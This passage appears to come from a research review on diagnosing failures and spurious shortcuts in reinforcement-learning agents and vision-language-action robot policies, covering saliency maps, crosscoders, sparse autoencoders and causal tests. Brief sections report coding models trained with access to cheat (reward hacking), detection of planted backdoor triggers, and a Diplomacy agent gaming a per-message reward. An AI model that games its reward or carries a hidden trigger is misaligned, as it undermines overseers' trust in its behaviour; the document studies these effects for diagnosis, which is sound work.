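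With only two tools, though, the experiment can't show whether the agent picked up the cue because it was good at the task or because it was getting better at it. The agent was improving on factual questions, so training reinforced searches and any cue that accompanied them. An agent that already used a tool well and had nothing left to learn might not pick up the cue.

Each result also comes from a single training run. An effect of 39 points is hard to attribute to chance, but differences of a few points mean little without knowing how much results vary between seeds. The 80% threshold is uncertain for the same reason. Extra searches on DeepMath fell from 11.7 points at a correlation of 80% to zero at 70%, but the drop might occur at a different correlation in repeated runs.

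To remove the shortcut, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus half a point for each unnecessary call. After this training, the cues raised the search rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index line was 92.8% instead of 83.0%.

This fixed the behaviour on maths problems, but it doesn't show that the agent learned to ignore the cue. The judge counts any web search on a maths problem as unnecessary, so the agent may just have learned never to search on maths problems. Factual questions that the agent can answer from memory would be a better test, because the cue might still trigger needless searches there.

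### How a viewpoint comes to stand for the task

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models. Developers make them by taking a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts and training it to imitate demonstrations. Each demonstration combines camera images, an instruction and the robot's movements. The instruction is supposed to determine what the robot does. But if each task is always filmed from its own camera position, the policy can identify the task from the image alone and ignore the instruction.

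Xing and colleagues found the conditions for reliance on irrelevant features in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that combines datasets different groups recorded separately. Each dataset covers few scenes, and images from different datasets have little in common. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The two tasks come from different datasets in the collection.

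Their mathematical explanation starts with two datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. They measure the link between task and viewpoint by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. In this case it equals

I = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and I is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, the four entropies are 2 bits each, so C is 8 and I falls to a third.

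Even then, the viewpoint shows which dataset an image belongs to, which rules out half of the tasks. The datasets must overlap to remove this clue. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on I that falls to zero as the overlap becomes complete.

Their experiments in LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, agree with this. Three policies took fewer shortcuts when the viewpoints within each dataset were more varied or when the two datasets' viewpoints were closer together. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and tied each one to its own task, one policy's success under new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

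They also corrected the behavior of the real robot described earlier, which followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction, by adding demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints. The shortcut degree, a human rating of how much the robot follows the wrong cue, fell from 0.6 to 0, and the success rate rose from 0.2 to 0.75.

Some of this improvement may have come from having more demonstrations. A useful control would add the same number of demonstrations of the third object from only one viewpoint. Another of the paper's repairs avoids part of this problem by using software to redraw the existing images from the other viewpoint. This repair reduced the shortcut degree to 0.15 and raised success to 0.55.

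Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify which cues the large-scale policies use. The policies that reached for the Coke can may have responded to the camera angle, the table, the robot arm or some combination of these.

### The same demonstrations with different backbones

Policies trained on the same demonstrations can learn different shortcuts, so the data alone doesn't determine which ones a policy learns. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained several vision-language-action models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. With the largest difference between viewpoints, a policy called π<sub>0</sub> attempted the wrong task in 99% of the swapped episodes, while a smaller one called SmolVLA never did.

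SmolVLA still succeeded in only 10% of those episodes, so it is a good reference for avoiding the shortcut but not for doing the task, since a robot can follow the right instruction and still miss the bowl.

Gerigk and colleagues replaced only SmolVLA's backbone, the pretrained network that processes images and text, to find out what makes the difference. The variant with π<sub>0</sub>'s backbone was the most prone to shortcuts. A backbone that scored better on general benchmarks also led to frequent shortcuts, so general ability is a poor guide to a policy's robustness.

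They then looked for the shortcut inside the policies. For each policy, they averaged the internal state from which it computes its actions, once for each of the two training combinations of task and viewpoint. Let h be the internal state when the instruction comes from one combination and the image from the other. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c<sub>task</sub>‖ − ‖h − c<sub>cue</sub>‖) / ‖c<sub>task</sub> − c<sub>cue</sub>‖,

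where c<sub>task</sub> is the average state for the combination with the same instruction and c<sub>cue</sub> the average for the one with the same viewpoint. If h is 3 units from c<sub>task</sub> and 1 unit from c<sub>cue</sub>, and the two averages are 4 units apart, m is 0.5. Positive values mean that the policy's state is closer to the one that goes with the viewpoint.

The margin requires only the first frame of each episode, so the robot doesn't have to move. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint difference, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy took the shortcut. But computing it requires knowing the cue in advance, so it can only measure shortcuts that researchers already suspect.

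Gerigk and colleagues next blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, image information moved every policy they examined towards the shortcut. In later layers, information from the instruction moved SmolVLA's state back towards the right task, but in the shortcut-prone policies this correction was weak or even reversed.

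This is a real example of the earlier two-car scenario, where both policies respond to the lake but only one also responds to the edge line. A saliency map might well highlight the background for SmolVLA too. Unlike SmolVLA, π<sub>0</sub> does not respond effectively to the instruction.

Their remedy, called task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. Training adjusts the classifier to succeed and the image features to make it fail. The image then becomes an unreliable guide to the task, and the policy learns to use the instruction. These are the average results over three seeds for the largest viewpoint difference:

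| Policy | Success, swapped viewpoints | Shortcuts, swapped viewpoints | Success, original viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π<sub>0.5</sub> combines two seeds for which scrubbing worked with a third that still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. On a real robot, where both the colour of a cup and a towel in the background indicated the task, scrubbing raised the success rate of SmolVLA with the older backbone from 0% to 100% in the swapped conditions, based on one training run per condition.

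These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength separately for each policy, partly by checking which setting gave the best success with swapped viewpoints. Someone who didn't know the cue couldn't do this, and how to set the strength from ordinary episodes is still an open problem.

After scrubbing, a simple classifier trained on the finished policy's image features could still identify the task. The policy had therefore stopped relying on the cue but kept the information. Finding a cue in a policy's internal state doesn't prove that the policy relies on it.

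Gerigk and colleagues also tried penalising attention to the image directly. This raised the instruction's measured share of influence on the internal state above 90% in every policy, but π<sub>0</sub> still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped episodes. Such shares, like the attention weights of the driving agents discussed earlier, predict a policy's behaviour poorly.

### Teaching a policy which changes to ignore

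Task scrubbing makes the image less useful for identifying the task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tried to separate the useful part of the image from the scenery, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained one network to produce the same summary of a video clip when the viewpoint, background or image quality changes, and a second network to summarise only those changes. A penalty discouraged the two summaries from sharing information. The robot policy then learned to predict the first network's summary of the next few moments and to base its actions partly on that prediction.

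The main test resembles the one above. The policies were trained on one group of tasks from the left and another from the right, then tested on each group from the opposite side.

| What the policy learned | Success | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| To imitate actions only | 0 | 0.73 |
| Also to predict an ordinary summary of the future | 0 | 0.65 |
| To predict a summary without the scenery | 0.44 | 0.06 |
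| Also to remove the scenery from its summary of the present | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The policies in the second and third rows are unusually similar. They have the same design and training images and differ only in what they learned to predict, so we can attribute the improvement to the separated summaries.

Predicting the future may not be necessary. In a test on a real robot, the full method raised success under swapped cues from 29.7% to 80.2% and eliminated the observed shortcuts. A version that used a summary of the present instead of the future reached 83.3% and also took no shortcuts. Prediction seemed to help by about five points under other visual changes, but the margins of error were about as large.

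Kim and colleagues also tested their policy in LIBERO scenes with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise. It succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on average, compared with 38.2% for a basic policy trained on the same altered images and 57.7% for the best of the other policies. Much of its lead over that best policy came from camera changes, where it succeeded in 68.4% of attempts, compared with 10.4%. It did worse than that policy with new backgrounds, at 70.0% compared with 93.6%.

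The method can only teach a policy to ignore the kinds of change included in training. Kim and colleagues note that it doesn't address cues such as the layout of objects or the wording of instructions. They also note that a background can be relevant in one task and spurious in another.

### At which stage does the weaker policy fail?

When nobody suspects a particular cue, an investigator can start by finding out where in the task the two policies differ. Ta and Le (2026), in *PACE-Bench*, ran three robot policies from the same 380 starting positions in LIBERO. Let W be the number of episodes that only the better policy completes, L the number that only the weaker one completes, and N the total. Episodes with the same outcome for both policies cancel out, so the gap in success is

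gap = (W − L) / N.

UniVLA won 97 episodes that OpenVLA lost and lost 22 that OpenVLA won, which gives a gap of 75/380, or 19.7 percentage points. Ta and Le then assign each of these episodes to the first required stage that the unsuccessful policy didn't complete, such as approaching the object, touching it, grasping it or putting it in place. The contribution of stage k to the gap is

(W<sub>k</sub> − L<sub>k</sub>) / N.

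A stage can have a negative contribution if the better policy fails there more often. This is how the three gaps divide:

| Better and weaker policy | Won / lost | Gap | Up to the grasp | After the grasp | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, OpenVLA | 97 / 22 | 19.7 points | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, UniVLA | 31 / 6 | 6.6 points | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, OpenVLA | 107 / 7 | 26.3 points | 52% | 33% | 15% |

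OpenVLA's main weakness is thus reaching and grasping objects. Once it had grasped an object, it held on 99.7% of the time, as often as π<sub>0.5</sub>. The comparison between π<sub>0.5</sub> and UniVLA is much less certain, because the net difference is only 25 episodes. The 95% intervals for the two shares in that comparison run from 4% to 52% and from 13% to 65%.

This analysis identifies the stage at which a policy fails but not the feature responsible. Suppose OpenVLA never gets near the right bowl. It may have inferred the task from the viewpoint and gone to another bowl, or it may have identified the right bowl from the instruction but aimed badly. The simulator records a failed approach in both cases. Ta and Le similarly call their attribution "behavioral rather than causal" because a missing stage doesn't identify the mechanism that prevented it.

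The stage at which a policy fails is still useful for choosing inputs. An investigator could compare the two policies' explanations on frames from the approach stage of the 97 episodes in which only UniVLA succeeded. Repeating the episodes from the same starting states with a different viewpoint would then give a double difference for each stage.

### Explaining failures with sparse features

A method called MIND, from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, looks inside the policy for an explanation. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector x of the policy's internal activity by

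x ≈ b + Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>,

where b is a constant vector, each u<sub>i</sub> is a learned direction and most of the strengths α<sub>i</sub> are zero. Each direction is a feature. In one OpenVLA model, about 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time.

Ahmed and colleagues name these features from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and the name must pass the same test on new episodes. During a run, MIND computes a weighted sum of how far the named features depart from their usual activity in successful episodes, and raises an alarm if the total stays high. The total divides exactly into a contribution from each feature, and a language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

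Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. We can't tell from the behavior alone whether the policy misestimated the bowl's position or chose to close too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the note gives the cause as choosing to close too early.

The notes may include only concepts on the list. If a concept's feature never becomes active, the notes may record that the policy didn't represent the concept, but not that the concept was false. For example, an inactive "grasped" feature is not reported as a failed grasp.

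This rule is sensible but still too permissive. A feature can be named after a concept even if it is active in only 5% of the cases where the concept is true, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy doesn't represent the concept. In one part of the real robot's policy, no feature qualified for a name, although a simple classifier could identify the concepts from the same activity almost perfectly. It would be safer to limit a note to the fact that the named feature stayed inactive.

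A feature's name also doesn't establish what the feature does. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by fixing a feature at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π<sub>0.5</sub>, however, doing this to a feature named for moving in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

MIND is much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. On π<sub>0.5</sub> in simulation, it caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. But the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about the same as a simple rule applied to the same features. The language model's answers about the grasp, the placing and the motion matched the recorded features 85% to 89% of the time, so most of the errors arise because the features don't contain enough information.

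The list of concepts is the biggest limitation for finding spurious features. It covers the gripper, the objects, the stages of the task and the robot's movements, but not the viewpoint or the background. If a robot fails because it infers its task from the background, a note might correctly describe an early decision to close the gripper but couldn't include the cause.

### Comparing two models' features

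MIND compares failed and successful episodes of one policy. Comparing two policies in the same way requires features that correspond between them, and training a separate autoencoder on each policy doesn't guarantee that. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several models. Each feature has a separate vector in each model, and the length of that vector shows how much the feature contributes in that model.

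*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses these lengths to score how far a feature belongs to each model. For a failing and a successful policy whose internal vectors have the same size, the failing policy's share of feature j is

share<sub>j</sub> = ‖d<sub>j,fail</sub>‖ / (‖d<sub>j,fail</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>j,ref</sub>‖),

where the d's are the feature's directions in the two policies. Lengths of 3 and 1 give a share of 0.75. A feature that responds to lakes and has a share close to 1 would be a good candidate for an intervention.

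Crosscoders can also find differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that a crosscoder may assign a concept to only one model when the other represents the same concept through a different combination of features. A lake feature could therefore seem unique to the failing car even if the successful car represents lakes too.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing versions aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for a planted trigger that changes a model's behaviour. It hypothesizes that learning features from the difference between the two models' activations may work better than a crosscoder, because that difference is what the investigator wants to explain.

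A learned shortcut may not involve a new feature. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares a language model before reinforcement learning with two versions trained on programming problems, only one of which had the access it needed to cheat. The internal directions for three concepts, including taking a shortcut, were almost the same in all three models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. A model that cheats may therefore differ from one that doesn't mainly in how often or how strongly it activates a direction they share. So the researchers scored each attempt along the shortcut direction, but they already knew which shortcut to look for.

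*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case to discovering a learned shortcut. The researchers trained a large language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate for territory, and looked for features that became more or less common during training. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were moving their units, and 1 point for gaining a supply centre. It learned to send duplicate messages, and the analysis showed that it had also begun writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing.

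This discovery is useful because the score alone wouldn't have revealed the habit. But Yan and colleagues gave the transcripts to a separate model, Gemma 3, and analysed that model's internal features, so the features describe the agent's text, not how the agent produced it. The habit also differs from reliance on an irrelevant part of the input, because it is an unrewarded behaviour that spread from a rewarded one.

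Their method was good at finding changes over training. After they grouped related features, 26 of 29 groups significantly helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. People benefited less, and in user studies, Yan and colleagues found that some seemingly interesting and helpful features may have made the agent harder to understand.

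## Why a difference in explanations may not be the cause of the failure

Blaming the lake for the stuck car's failure requires four inferences: that the lake's brightness in the map means the policy relies on it, that this reliance leads to a wrong action, that the wrong action makes the episode fail, and that something in training taught the policy to rely on the lake. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other three are right.

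### From the map to reliance

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on attribution techniques that are complete and linear, including popular ones such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These techniques give each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. A technique is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, a feature's number depends only on its own term.

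For such a sum, the lake's number is the value of the lake's term for this input minus the average value of that term over the baselines. It doesn't depend on how the term changes when the lake changes slightly. Suppose the lake covers 6% of the image and the only baseline is an image with no lake. Here are the lake's terms in three invented policies:

| Policy | No lake | Lake covers 5% | Lake covers 6% | Attribution |
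|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B get the same attribution, but only B steers differently when the lake gets slightly smaller. C gets an attribution of zero even though it also responds to that change.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every complete and linear attribution technique, a test based on the attributions can be no better than guessing. In the worst case, it detects a given behaviour near the input no more often than it raises a false alarm. The same holds for tests of whether a model relies on a spurious feature. The proof assumes that the class of models includes some that behave differently near the input and make up for it elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baselines include feature values some distance from those of the input.

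The theorems are narrower than the title suggests. A technique that fails in the worst case may still do well on the networks that training produces. The theorems don't cover gradient saliency or blur maps, because those methods aren't complete. In the table, each attribution correctly gives the effect of removing the lake altogether, which may be all the investigator wants to know.

The investigator can query the policy repeatedly with altered inputs to see how it responds to smaller changes. This usually takes less compute than running episodes, but the investigator has to know which feature to alter.

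Two maps can also differ by chance, and the seed baseline of 0.924 for Atari agents may be unusually high. *Signal or noise?* reports a corresponding figure of only 0.52 for networks that classify electrocardiograms, although all of them performed well. A correlation of 0.5 between two maps would therefore be ordinary for those networks.

### From reliance to a wrong action

Even if the map is right and the policy does rely on the lake, the lake may be helping. Suppose a bend needs a steering signal of 4, and the policy's signal is the sum of 2 from the lane line and 1 from the lake. That total of 3 is too weak, so the car runs wide. Without the lake, the signal would be 2, and the car would run even wider.

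A policy contrast would still make the lake look like the cause of the failure. Suppose the reference policy gets its whole signal of 4 from the line. If perturbation saliency is half the square of each weight, as in the earlier example with four policies, the lake's saliency is 0.5 for the failing policy and 0 for the reference. The failing policy has the same weights as the one that looked like a clear case of relying on the lake. But its problem is that it responds weakly to the line, which has a saliency of 2 for the failing policy and 8 for the reference.

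On a gentler bend, the same reliance does harm:

| Signal needed | Error with the lake | Error without the lake | Effect of removing the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 too strong | None | Corrects the steering |
| 2.5 | 0.5 too strong | 0.5 too weak | Error stays the same size |
| 4 | 1 too weak | 2 too weak | Makes the error worse |

If the line contributes ℓ to the signal and the lake contributes a positive amount k, removing the lake reduces the error only on bends that need a signal below ℓ + k/2. An investigator who averages over gentle and sharp bends might find no effect, even though removing the lake changes the error on almost every bend. The effect is therefore worth reporting separately for each kind of bend.

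A harmful feature can look harmless in a test, just as a blur map can miss two features that substitute for each other. If the lake and the grass are each enough to make the car stop, it will still stop if you remove only one. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar "hydra effect" inside neural networks, where disabling a component that seemed important doesn't change the behaviour because other pathways compensate. Removing both features at once would reveal the problem, but a scene with 20 features has 190 pairs to test.

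### Wrong attention or a wrong decision?

A policy may also respond to all the right features and still choose the wrong action. Guo and colleagues tried to tell such mistakes apart from those where the agent misses something important. For each of five Atari games, they collected 100 frames from just before a PPO agent lost a life. (They left out Freeway because the agent played it almost perfectly.)

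They used correlation and KL divergence, as in their other comparisons, to measure how similar the agent's maps were to predicted human gaze in these frames and in 100 ordinary frames from the same game. If the similarity was lower before failures, they blamed the agent's perception, and if it was higher, they blamed its decisions.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity fell significantly on both measures (p ≤ 0.01). In one frame, the agent's map highlighted the bottom of a ladder when it should have highlighted the player's character and a nearby enemy. Frostbite showed the same pattern. As an enemy approached the character from the left, the agent's map highlighted the entrance to an igloo.

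In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the similarity rose. The Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted both Pac-Man and a ghost, much as the predicted gaze did, but the agent ran into the ghost anyway. In Seaquest, the map highlighted the empty oxygen bar, but the agent didn't refill it. In one Breakout mistake, the map missed the ball, and in another it highlighted the ball but the agent didn't save it, although it still could have.

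A failing agent's map may contain nothing suspicious. If the failing and successful policies' maps both highlight the ghost, comparing the maps won't explain why only one policy runs into it. Comparing how the two policies score their available actions would be more useful.

Still, these results are only moderate evidence for two kinds of mistake. The gaze model was least accurate in Montezuma's Revenge, where its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.447, compared with 0.666 in Ms. Pac-Man. It also learned from expert play, which contains few situations as bad as those just before an agent loses a life. If its predictions get worse in such frames, the similarity between predicted gaze and the agent's attention would fall even if the agent's attention were fine.

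In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghost is right next to Pac-Man just before a capture, so any two maps that highlight these characters will overlap more than usual. Highlighting on the ghost shows that it affects the agent's output, but not that the agent has learned to avoid it.

### From a wrong action to a failed episode

Even a clearly wrong action may not have caused the episode to fail. Agents can recover from many mistakes, and a tiny early error can grow into a failure. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes such compounding errors in policies that learn from an expert's demonstrations. A small deviation takes the policy into states that the expert rarely visited, where its actions are less accurate, so it deviates further.

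Suppose a car starts 1 cm off course. If every step adds another centimetre, the car is 51 cm off course after 50 steps. If every step instead increases the existing error by 10%, the car is about 117 cm off after 50 steps and about 138 metres off after 100.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that simple policies trained by imitation can't avoid exponential error growth in some tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, even when the expert and the physics are stable. With discrete actions, the error grows at most polynomially. Reinforcement learning agents train in the states their own mistakes lead to, so their errors should compound less in familiar scenes. But on a new map, they can still reach states they never trained in.

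Compounding errors can make an effect of the failure look like its cause. Suppose the car steers slightly too little at step 90 because the policy responds weakly to the edge line. By step 110 the car is on the grass, the line is out of view, and the map highlights the lake. The policy's attention shifted because the car had already left the road. The attention shift that Shi and colleagues observed might have arisen this way.

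An investigator can plot the lake's saliency at each step alongside J(t), the expected return if the reference policy takes over at step t. If the saliency rises only after J(t) has fallen, the lake probably didn't cause the fall. The investigator can also put the reference policy in control at the same spot on the grass. If the lake is also salient for that policy, the car's position may explain the saliency.

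Retraining can help too. In DAgger, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reaches, and the policy retrains with these corrections. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant of DAgger to test whether carrying out longer sequences of actions between decisions helps robots mainly by reducing compounding errors.

For the stuck car, the expert could supply corrections for off-course positions at bends without a lake. If the retrained car then gets round the original bend with the lake in view, it probably got stuck mainly because it hadn't learned to recover.

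### Shifting the actions to find out which ones matter

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, offer a partial answer to the question of which actions drive the return. Their method adds a small random shift to each action before the environment carries it out. It records the shifts, states, actions and rewards over many episodes, and learns a much simpler model with one cause, Z, and one outcome, the return Y:

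Y = αZ + noise.

Z summarises the states and actions of a whole episode, and α is the strength of its effect on the return. The method also learns how shifts in the actions shift Z. Training adjusts both parts until the simple model responds to the shifts roughly as the real system does. Each part is a sum of separate terms for each variable at each step, so people can see which variables matter and when.

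Suppose that shifting the stuck car's steering to the left between steps 85 and 95 raises the return, but shifting it after step 100 does not. Then the decisive actions came before the map became bright on the lake.

The method found real weaknesses in policies for swinging a pendulum upright. One policy received more reward when swinging clockwise from the lower right than counterclockwise from the lower left, although the task is symmetrical. Another let the pendulum tip over after reaching the top. The method showed that more negative torque towards the end of the episode would help, and further analysis confirmed this.

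In simulated table tennis, low rewards were associated with the robot arm swinging forward too early. The robot also had more trouble returning balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net, which agreed with a separate analysis of its misses.

The method shifts only actions, and it does so at random, so it can establish that the shifts affect the return. But the finding about early swings concerns the arm's position, which is part of the state. The arm moves in response to the ball, so an early swing may partly result from a difficult ball.

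Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution is essentially unique only for a particular class of systems, and they note that image inputs may need extra processing first. Their method also doesn't show which feature of the observation led to a decisive action, so an investigator would still need to test the lake's effect.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) instead learns a causal graph from recorded play, but experts must choose the features, and the method assumes these include everything relevant.

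### From the failure back to training

Even if the lake caused the failure, we don't know why the policy learned to rely on it. This is hard to establish, as in the examples from Greydanus and colleagues, who used blur maps to diagnose agents that never reached human scores in three Atari games.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in the corridors of a maze while avoiding ghosts. The saliency maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. Eating the dots changes a corridor's appearance, so Greydanus and colleagues thought the agents were using the corridors to work out where Pac-Man was. They then noticed that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it, and suggested that this reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that getting caught is bad.

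This is plausible, but Greydanus and colleagues don't report retraining the agents with a penalty for getting caught, which would have been a good test. The original reward also discourages getting caught, because an agent that loses its last life can't collect any more points. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that expected to earn one point per step indefinitely would value its future at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, all of which it would lose with its last life. Losing an earlier life would reduce that value much less, so the incentive to avoid getting caught may still have been too weak.

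Guo and colleagues' agents did respond to ghosts in the same game. The researchers describe losing a life as a large penalty, which might support the diagnosis. But their agents used a different algorithm and sometimes got caught even when they responded to the ghosts.

In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the weak agent's map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen rather than the platform it needed to reach next. In the racing game Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains rather than the car ahead. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that these policies seemed "stuck focusing on distractor objects".

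Again, no reported experiment changed these objects or the training. The agents might have needed more training, a different reward or a network that was better at detecting small objects. The maps can't show which of these explanations is right, and each calls for a different remedy.

The difference between two policies is sometimes due to chance. If a lake appears before every left-hand bend in training, the random seed may determine whether a policy learns to rely on the lake or the edge line. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) starts from the premise that equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders. A ranking that correctly describes each model must then change when retraining produces the other model. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it never leaves two features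 tied.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging feature importance scores over many retrained models. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings flipped, but equally useful features tied. Caraker and colleagues don't study agents, but their argument applies to any pair of policies that can succeed in training by relying on different cues.

For the stuck car, the correlation between lakes and bends would explain why a policy could learn to rely on the lake. The random seed might explain why this policy did and the reference policy didn't. Developers can address the correlation, but if they only switch to a seed that works, the next training run has the same risk.

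### Who decides that the mountains are irrelevant?

Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the agent in Enduro used the mountains "presumably as a navigation anchor". The mountains could therefore help it drive, which calling them a distraction rules out by assumption.

Scenery can help a policy measure distance. Suppose a car is 5 units from the edge of the road, but its camera has swung to one side, so the edge appears only 3 units away. The mountains are so distant that their position in the image depends only on the camera's swing, and they appear 2 units from their usual place. A policy that adds 3 and 2 gets the correct distance. It needs the mountains to correct for the swing, even though they carry no information about the car's distance from the edge.

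In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use the term suppressor variable for a feature that helps a model predict an outcome but doesn't predict it by itself. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may use age to adjust for that variation. They show that many popular attribution techniques assign importance to such features, so a feature's importance doesn't establish that the feature itself predicts the outcome.

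If an investigator edits the image to put the mountains back in their usual place, the policy's estimate falls from 5 to 3, so the policy relies on the mountains. But if they swing the real camera, the edge and the mountains both move in the image, and the estimate stays at 5. If the mountains were removed from training, the policy would be unable to correct for the swing.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what else the policy can observe and which environments it will encounter. If a successful reference policy ignores the mountains, they aren't necessary, but they may still be useful. A better test is to train several agents with the mountains and several without, and compare their returns in the environments that matter. If the agents trained without mountains do at least as well, and the others fail when the mountains change, the mountains are a bad feature to rely on.

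### Asking language models why an agent failed

Language models can turn the record of a failed episode into a readable explanation, but the explanation may be convincing without being based on the record. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* with GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 47 failures from Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross ice without falling into holes, and 44 from Lunar Lander, where it must land a spacecraft. Their printed example of a Lunar Lander prompt lists the state, action and reward for the last 50 steps.

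Both tasks are well known, so the models might have recalled typical failures instead of analysing the data. To check this, the researchers disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name and reversing how the prompt presented the state. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's became less correct, but they scored about the same or higher on the other measures, including helpfulness.

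This suggests that two of the models relied partly on memory, but an unfamiliar layout may just be harder to read. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, and only one person checked the grades. The disguise was mild, so the models may still have recognised the task. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The models also had no information about how the policy worked. A record of an episode can show that the spacecraft tilted too far before it crashed, but not which part of the observation led the policy to fire the wrong engine. Giving a language model both policies' saliency maps would let it describe how they differ, but its explanation would be no more reliable than the maps.

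### How much searching can an unreliable map save?

Explanations can be useful even if they only suggest what to test. Guo and colleagues agree with Atrey and colleagues that saliency maps are exploratory, but argue that comparing the maps with human gaze shows researchers which cases are most likely to lead to useful hypotheses.

Suppose, for illustration, that one of 20 features in a scene caused the failure. To test a feature, the failing and successful policies each run for 200 episodes with it and 200 without it, for a total of 800 episodes. Testing the features in random order would take an average of 10.5 tests, or 8,400 episodes, to find the cause.

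If the investigator first tests the three features that differ most between the two policies' maps, and the cause is among them 80% of the time, the average falls to 4 tests, or 3,200 episodes. Even if the cause is among them only 30% of the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance, the average is 9 tests.

Testing fewer features also reduces the risk of blaming the wrong one. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 20 harmless features will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, compared with 19% for four features.

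If the first few suspected features turn out not to cause the failure, the investigator has to keep looking. It makes sense to save some tests for features that look the same in both maps, because comparing maps can miss a feature such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.
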